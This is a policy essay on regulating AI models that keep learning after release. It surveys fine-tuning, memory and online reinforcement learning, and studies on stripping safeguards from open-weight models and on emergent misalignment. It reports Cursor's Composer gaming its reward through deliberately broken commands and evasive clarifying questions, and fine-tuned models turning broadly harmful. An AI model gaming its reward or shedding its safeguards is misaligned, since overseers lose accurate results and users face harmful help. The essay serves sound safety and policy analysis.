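# Can regulation permit some kinds of AI model learning and forbid others?

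## What counts as learning, and what would a rule have to tell apart?

An AI model can change after its developer releases it. A bank can retrain it on the bank's own documents, a chat product can keep notes on each user, and researchers are building systems that adjust themselves as they work. Much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product whose capabilities (what it can do at its best) can be measured before release. If the model keeps learning, those measurements describe an earlier version. A ban on all later change would forbid repairs and ordinary customisation along with the dangerous changes, so lawmakers have reason to look for a more selective rule.

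In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) asked whether regulation could permit certain kinds of change and not others. He also asked how hard it would be for users to add harmful capabilities or tendencies to a model, and whether they could do so without intending to or even knowing. He left these questions open because the answers may depend heavily on the form the technology takes, but a year later there is more technology to examine.

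### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Together, the weights determine the model's output for a given input. They start as random numbers. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text. The program compares the prediction with the actual next word, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

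After enough of these steps the model can write and reason, but no single weight holds a fact or a rule. Grammar, chemistry and politeness are all stored across the same weights, so new training can damage old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a lay account from January 2026, describes this "catastrophic forgetting", which researchers first saw in tiny models more than 35 years ago and still find in large ones. Developers reduce it by mixing old training material in with the new.

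Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Training on examples resembles pretraining. A law firm might supply a few thousand questions with good answers, and the weights shift until the model answers similarly. Reinforcement learning uses rewards and doesn't need correct answers. The model acts, a rule scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

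Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives an example from Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It sets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The model isn't given p. Jain writes that its weights presumably come to encode some estimate of p, but the engineers leave that to the training process and can only infer what the model learned from the rewards they set.

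Adapters reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables and adds their product, which has the same shape, to the original. If the short side of each thin table is eight numbers long, the two hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it needs about as much memory as one short phone video. Adapters are less suited to large changes, just as it would take a great many sticky notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

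Who can retrain a model depends on where its weights are kept. A hosted model's weights stay on its provider's servers, so customers can fine-tune it only through the provider. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it on their own machines without telling its developer.

### Learning that leaves the weights alone

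A model can also behave differently because its context window contains different text. The window holds everything the model reads while producing an answer, including the conversation so far, and empties when the session ends. A few examples of an unfamiliar notation in the window are often enough for the model to start using it, an effect OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. Some current windows hold a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) or more. The 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book.

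Stored memory gets around that because software saves text outside the model and puts it back into the window later. Chat products summarise past conversations into a profile of the user, coding tools load a file of project instructions at the start of each session, and retrieval systems search a database for passages relevant to the question. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so it has to read the text again each time.

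*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) puts these mechanisms on a four-level scale. It represents the system's internal state as z, which may include past inputs and outputs, memories and weights, and treats each answer to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of possible answers for every user on every day. The other three levels differ in where experience enters z: in-context learning puts it in the conversation, storage-based learning in an external store, and parameter-based learning in the system's own parameters, chiefly its weights.

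Suppose a company forbids its programmers to write customers' names into log files, but its coding assistant does so anyway. If the assistant is frozen, a programmer can correct the mistake and see it again in the next request. With in-context learning, the correction lasts only until the session ends. A storage-based assistant adds "never log customer names" to an instruction file that it loads every day, and anyone on the team can open the file, read the line and delete it. At the parameter-based level, the vendor records which of the assistant's edits programmers keep or reject, and retrains the weights on that record until the assistant leaves names out unprompted. There is then no written instruction that the team can read or delete. An engineer could restore an older copy of the weights, but would lose whatever else the newer copy had learned.

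A model can learn a bad lesson in the same ways, for instance that some security check is unnecessary. A rule that covered only changes to the model's weights would miss a lesson held in the conversation or the file.

A system can combine these levels freely, and both the store and the weights can belong to one user or serve everybody. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve "continual learning" for adaptation that happens automatically while the system is in use. They exclude one-off fine-tuning that a user orders and new versions that a provider releases, because neither is automatic. This boundary is sensible for a paper on testing methods but would hardly suit a law, since a model that has learned to help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether it learned during use or from a file of examples that somebody uploaded.

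### Capability, tendency and safeguard

The verb "learn" also covers different results. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish what a system can potentially do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do under given conditions (its propensities, or tendencies). Planning many steps ahead and assisting with a chemical synthesis are capabilities, while refusing, telling the truth and taking a certain tone are tendencies. Wilf-Townsend makes much the same distinction between acquiring the ability to conduct a cyberattack and regaining, through use, a bias that the developer had removed. Wilf-Townsend also worries that a user might permanently wear away a model's safeguards, the training or filtering meant to stop it from giving harmful help.

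Safeguards are hard to classify under this scheme. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs, so retraining the model does not change it. A trained tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, like its other tendencies, and retraining can remove it. If a model knows how to write malicious code but has learned to refuse, fine-tuning that removes the refusal adds no capability to the model, but it gives users access to code they could not get from it before. Read literally, a rule against teaching models dangerous capabilities would allow this fine-tuning.

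The reverse case is harder to object to. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that assists a security researcher and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect of getting better at legitimate work. Its conversational manner may not have changed at all. They also imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. In a real example of spillover, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more likely to mention goblins. A rule could classify learning by the trainer's aim if training affected only what the trainer intended, but it can have other effects.

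Some changes make a system more dangerous without involving learning in any useful sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues set aside single facts, such as a memorised password, and "affordances", meaning a system's tools and permissions. An assistant that gains access to a company's payment system can do more harm even if its weights and notes stay the same. A rule about learning would not cover this case, so other rules would be needed.

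### Who causes the change

The provider is the most obvious source. It retrains, tests and replaces its models, and can undo its own work. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after its researchers found unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian account of Axios reporting. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including badly configured tasks and opportunities to cheat.

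Customers can change a model too. Anyone other than the original provider who does so is called a downstream modifier, and some are sizeable companies that make major changes. Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), a Cursor vice president says the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. By that measure, the modifier did most of the training, and a law that placed its duties on the original provider would apply to the wrong company.

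A system can also change through ordinary use, without anyone deciding on the particular change. Composer is again the best documented case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. The model twice learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately issuing a broken command on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Without a fix, its editing rate would have collapsed. Cursor's staff noticed both problems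 and changed the scoring.

It is hard to say who caused those two habits. Engineers wrote the scoring rule, programmers supplied the reactions, and the optimisation produced behaviour that neither group wanted. Dividing the liability is a further problem. A rule for such cases is hard to design because no one submitted a harmful example or asked for a harmful result.

### What is in use in December 2026

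In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. That still appears to be true. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, wrote in August that every model his readers had ever used stopped changing the day its training ended. One possible exception is the company Writer's "self-evolving" models, which Radical Ventures says periodically incorporate short-term insights into their weights. Radical Ventures is an investor in Writer, so its description calls for some caution.

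Cursor's products come closest among those with a public technical account. When Jain described Tab in September 2025, it was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to put a version into service and gather the data for the next training step. The company has to move quickly because the training method correctly estimates which way to move the weights only if the data come from the version now in training, so each update makes the previous data out of date. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer's gains were smaller. In a live comparison, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

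Whether Tab and Composer "learn in use" depends on the period considered. During the hours a given version is in service, its weights are fixed and the same for every user. Over a month, use changes the weights many times. On the scale proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, this could count as parameter-based learning, because deployment experience changes the weights, or as a rapid series of new releases, which they exclude. If a statute treated "new versions" and "continual learning" differently, companies like Cursor could choose which label to use. Unlike with a model that rewrites itself mid-conversation, the company tests each version before anyone uses it, so an inspector could still intervene at that stage.

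Memory features are far more common, and are now standard in ChatGPT and Claude, but it is less clear how much a system learns through them. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that a user's correction rarely has any effect beyond the incident that prompted it. In a test reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played the opening part of an obscure card-based game up to 30 times, with access to the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. Their scores did not rise with practice and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced human reached. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added between 2 and 3.5 objectives to the models' scores, and a more specific guide later added more. Good notes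 therefore improved performance without changing the weights, but the models were poor at writing such notes.

That finding was soon outdated. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the testers have since banned. Finding a loophole takes a narrower ability than mastering a game, but it still offers a regulator little reassurance. Doubao (2026) reports that agents on its EdgeBench tasks improve from feedback over a 12-hour run. Learning through text works in some settings and fails in others, and which settings those are has been changing within months.

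### Whether the weights need to change at all

Researchers disagree about whether text will be enough. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models could transform society even if they never learn continually. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains the argument more fully before disputing it. The argument is that new employees often need six months to become useful, so if a context window could hold six months of experience, a model could learn the job there without needing to update its weights.

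Patel replies that a context window cannot keep growing with every user and every task, and that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them generalise. He adds that between 30% and 50% of a lab's computing goes on serving users, where a model meets real tasks and makes real mistakes, yet almost none of that computing improves the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in context may only recombine ideas the model already has, whereas changing its weights could let it form new ones. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the middle position that notes can supply missing information, but gains in intelligence have to wait for the next generation of models.

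Prototypes of the weight-changing kind exist. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. A successor called Hope has layers that update at different speeds, so that fast ones take in new information while slow ones keep older knowledge. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights and the largest full Hope model 1.3 billion, both far fewer than a commercial system. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less, and that systems that run several learning mechanisms at once become very hard to control.

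In November 2026, the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by the outlet's automated newsroom, reported that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had given an open-weight model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and a programming workspace, with the usual training tools switched off. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to evaluate and confirm every version a model makes of itself before it is used.

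The dispute matters for regulation because if notes become the main way systems learn, much of what a system has learned will remain in files that an inspector can read, which won't be the case if weight updates do.

Cost will probably decide where weight updates appear first. Providers keep prices down by serving many people at once from one shared set of weights, and they would lose that saving if each user had a separate set. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the early uses to be updates that many customers share, or private versions for companies that pay to have a model trained on their own code and documents. Tunguz similarly reasons that a coding agent might earn back its per-user cost over a long session, while a one-off question would not. Jackson and colleagues were already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations in March 2026. Wilf-Townsend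 warned that learning models could leave regulators with at least as many models as there are users. If cost limits who gets a separate model, the number of models would first rise towards the number of large corporate customers, and each customer would have a version that no one outside the company and its supplier has tested.

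## How easily can a user add a harmful capability on purpose?

"Adding a harmful capability" can mean any of three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose someone wants a downloaded model to break into a certain make of office router. If the model is able to do it but refuses, the user only has to remove the refusal. If it complies but succeeds once in fifty attempts, the user has to improve a skill it partly has. If it has no information about the router, because the manufacturer never published how the device works, the user has to find that information and train the model on it.

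### Removing refusals

A user can train away a model's refusals without teaching it new facts, because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer. The user doesn't need expertise in the dangerous subject either, since anyone can see whether a model answered or declined. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company was about to release. Training that rewarded compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on a hard science test.

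Others manage it with far fewer resources. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports the group's finding that free tools can remove a small model's refusals in minutes. One small Meta model from 2024 scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety test before its refusals were removed and about 3 afterwards. Many users can skip that step, because in late September 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

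Larger models offer little more resistance. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found removing safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" on models with near-frontier capabilities.

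The terrorism test measures whether a model gives users what they asked for, but its makers acknowledge that a complete answer may still be useless to the person reading it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, they found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. They also found that unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. However, a hosted model's provider can refuse a fine-tuning job, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. Guerra cautions that closed models can also be tampered with.

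### Teaching what the model lacks

To improve a skill the model already partly has, the user needs practice problems and a way to score the model's attempts. Computer security has both, and a program can check within seconds whether an attack on a practice machine worked. In biology, an expert may have to judge the answer, and sometimes only an experiment can show whether it is right.

Adding knowledge that the model lacks takes more work. The user has to obtain data that the original training left out, judge which of it is accurate, and check what the model has learned. A user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may train the model on errors without noticing.

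Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data and rely on the difficulty of adding it later. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such omissions slow adversaries down but don't stop them. If the data are public and the weights are open, someone can train the knowledge back in, and researchers have partly done so with Evo 2. This used to take time and experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants now do much of the technical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also finds that leaving data out works, but that fine-tuning may undo it.

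Users can also get training data from other models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a closed model's harmless-looking answers can make it better at harmful tasks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had mostly tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models further.

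For biology, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web as it worked and to do better on specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High" on its internal risk scale. In biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

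The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused them all, while the retrained version scored above the expert level of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the lack of refusals and the use of a browser. The retrained model remained worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

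The cybersecurity training had almost no effect. Scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals. Browsing produced useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. The model already had extensive training in these general skills, and a few hundred puzzles added little.

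The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the weights.

A more thorough attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that they did not add back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also gave the rival open-weight models no malicious training, so part of gpt-oss's lead over them comes from that extra training.

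METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published its thresholds for rating a model High, so outsiders could not check how close gpt-oss had come to them.

METR also points out that the threat model leaves out a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker. Such a company might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then release the new weights for others to build on. This case is harder for a rule about learning to address than the rich criminal, because the start-up would be doing legitimate work at every step and might never intend to add anything harmful.

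### Newer open-weight models

OpenAI gave particular weight to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could carry open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Developers therefore need to test absolute risk too, and to repeat the test as models improve.

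Few developers seem to test how easily users could add harmful capabilities to their open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta gave its Muse Spark Open model, released in October 2026, extra safety training because users can modify it. Mint reports that the model passed Meta's own release criteria, but doesn't mention any worst-case retraining like OpenAI's.

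Open-weight models have become more capable. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed a simulated network attack in one attempt, though one success does not show how reliably it could do so. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models in the comparison did so on 20 on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more practical result from October 2026, in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases.

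These results came from capabilities the models already had when developers released them. Removing a model's refusals costs about the same whether the model is weak or strong, so the cheapest kind of tampering gives access to more capabilities with each stronger release.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A rule against adding capabilities assumes that one can tell when training has added one. For reinforcement learning, researchers dispute whether it adds any.

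The answer to this dispute depends on how many tries a model gets. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, a single try nearly always fails, so someone who tests the model once would conclude that it lacks the ability. But 128 tries include at least one success about 92% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models caught up and then solved more when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version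 when both had 128 tries.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's rare correct answers to hard problems. On one test it had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained a valid derivation. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had also left them unable to find some others. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

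*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A curriculum sets the order in which a model meets its training tasks, typically from easy to hard. This order could plausibly matter because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A model that never solves a hard problem learns nothing from it, but practice on easier problems may help it start solving the hard one. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the methods of the time, and suggested that longer training and richer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Their evidence comes from fairly small models in early 2025, so it can't settle what the largest training runs do now.

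If Yue and colleagues are right, a ban on adding capabilities would miss much of the harmful reinforcement learning. A defendant could show that the original model already succeeded at the task once in 300 tries, so the training added no capability. But some attacks are practical only if they take few tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many tries, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

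If the critics are right, the ban would cover some real cases, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the original model could not do the task. Whether it could depends on how many tries the test allows, and no number is obviously correct. A legislature could avoid the question by limiting how often a model may succeed at a dangerous task within a fixed number of tries or a fixed budget. The rule would apply to the model's reliability, whether or not the underlying ability was new.

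### Adding capabilities without training

Tools are the simplest way to add a capability without training. OpenAI had earlier found that web browsing substantially improved scores on biology risk tests, so Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser. Because they also trained the model to use the browser better, their study doesn't show how much the tool would have contributed alone. They note that other researchers have improved models' performance by dividing the work among several agents, and they expect specialist security software to help too. The browser didn't help with the hacking puzzles, which shows that the gain depends heavily on the task.

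Instruction files supply knowledge as text, as the strategy guide did in Epoch AI's board-game test. A stored skill goes further by saving a procedure, often as a text file with program code attached, which an agent loads when it meets a matching task. One expert can write the file and thousands of people can copy it, with no training run and no computing cost beyond ordinary use. In the router example, someone who had worked out how the device functions could put that knowledge in a file without retraining the model.

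A rule that covers only weights would miss capabilities added through tools and files. If lawmakers widened it to include these, it would apply to every programmer who writes project instructions for a coding assistant, and they would need another way to identify the dangerous tools and files. Such files leave the model's trained refusals in place, so a user who wants help with something plainly harmful may change the weights to remove the refusals and then supply the missing knowledge as text.

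### From a capable model to a capable user

A model's test scores can overstate what a person achieves with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

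Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

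The transcripts help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. Novices would have had trouble catching these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, and several generations have appeared since. It also had only nine completions in total, too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

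Other obstacles do not depend on the model. Guerra told RAND that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In August, she told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

Cybersecurity offers less of this protection. An agent that can run commands carries out the attack itself, so success doesn't depend on the user's practical skill the way laboratory work does. A working exploit is also ready to use as soon as it is written.

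How soon such abilities reach downloadable models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and estimates of that lag vary with the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capabilities. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

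By any of these figures, strict control over who may fine-tune a hosted model delays a user who wants to add a harmful capability by less than a year. After that, the user can probably download a model of similar strength and remove its refusals at home.

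## How can a user make a model worse without meaning to?

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do some ordinary job better, such as answering customers or marking homework. But fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safeguards or give it new bad tendencies, and the training data may contain nothing to warn them.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early demonstration that users can make a model worse without meaning to. They fine-tuned two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of everyday requests with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.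 Each fine-tuning run went through its dataset once.

Before and after training, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the worst score. Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The Llama model's rate started below 1% in every case and rose to 16.1% after Alpaca, 12.1% after Dolly and 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct.

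Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns from new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict, so that practice at complying with requests makes a model more willing to comply with harmful ones. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 examples did no better.

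They give the example of a chatbot for high school students. Its maker trusts the original model's safeguards, so after fine-tuning the model on teaching material, the maker never checks whether it still refuses harmful requests.

More recent results are less uniform. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models with LoRA on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school maths problems (GSM8k), science reasoning questions (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and classified the answers with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content. The table gives the percentage of answers classified as harmful for the version of each model that did best at its new task.

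| Model | Before training | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 combinations and fell in the other five, and many of the changes were small. The two largest increases, both on ARC, are misleading. ARC's answers are single letters, and the Qwen models learned the format so thoroughly that they often answered the safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A model that answers "B" when someone asks how to build a bomb can no longer hold a conversation, but it hasn't become more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone measuring a model's safety also check whether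 it still writes coherently.

The results also depended on the choice of test questions. After training on GSM8k, Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness rate was well below its original level on one set of unsafe questions and above it on another. Under a rule that forbade any increase in harmful answers, the same model would pass or fail depending on which set the regulator chose.

The two studies used different models, training methods and judges, so their percentages are not comparable. Their results may be more consistent than they first appear, because Qi and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data by default. In the 2026 runs, safety generally worsened during the first and second passes and then improved by the fifth. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why it recovers. A user who trains only briefly to save money might therefore stop when the model is least safe.

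### Emergent misalignment

Weakening a model's refusals does harm only when somebody makes a harmful request. In 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment, and it can affect even people who ask innocent questions.

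*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o behaved after training on the study's main dataset, which contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. After this training, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

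*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two control experiments that Betley's team also ran. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the second control, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for an educational purpose, such as a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly identical. The difference was in what the examples implied about the assistant, which seems malicious when it hides flaws in a stranger's program but not when it gives a teacher flawed samples on request. A rule that listed forbidden content would have to treat the original insecure-code dataset and the educational one alike.

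The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team originally found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The team picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, so the 6% is the better guide to how often the problem appears.

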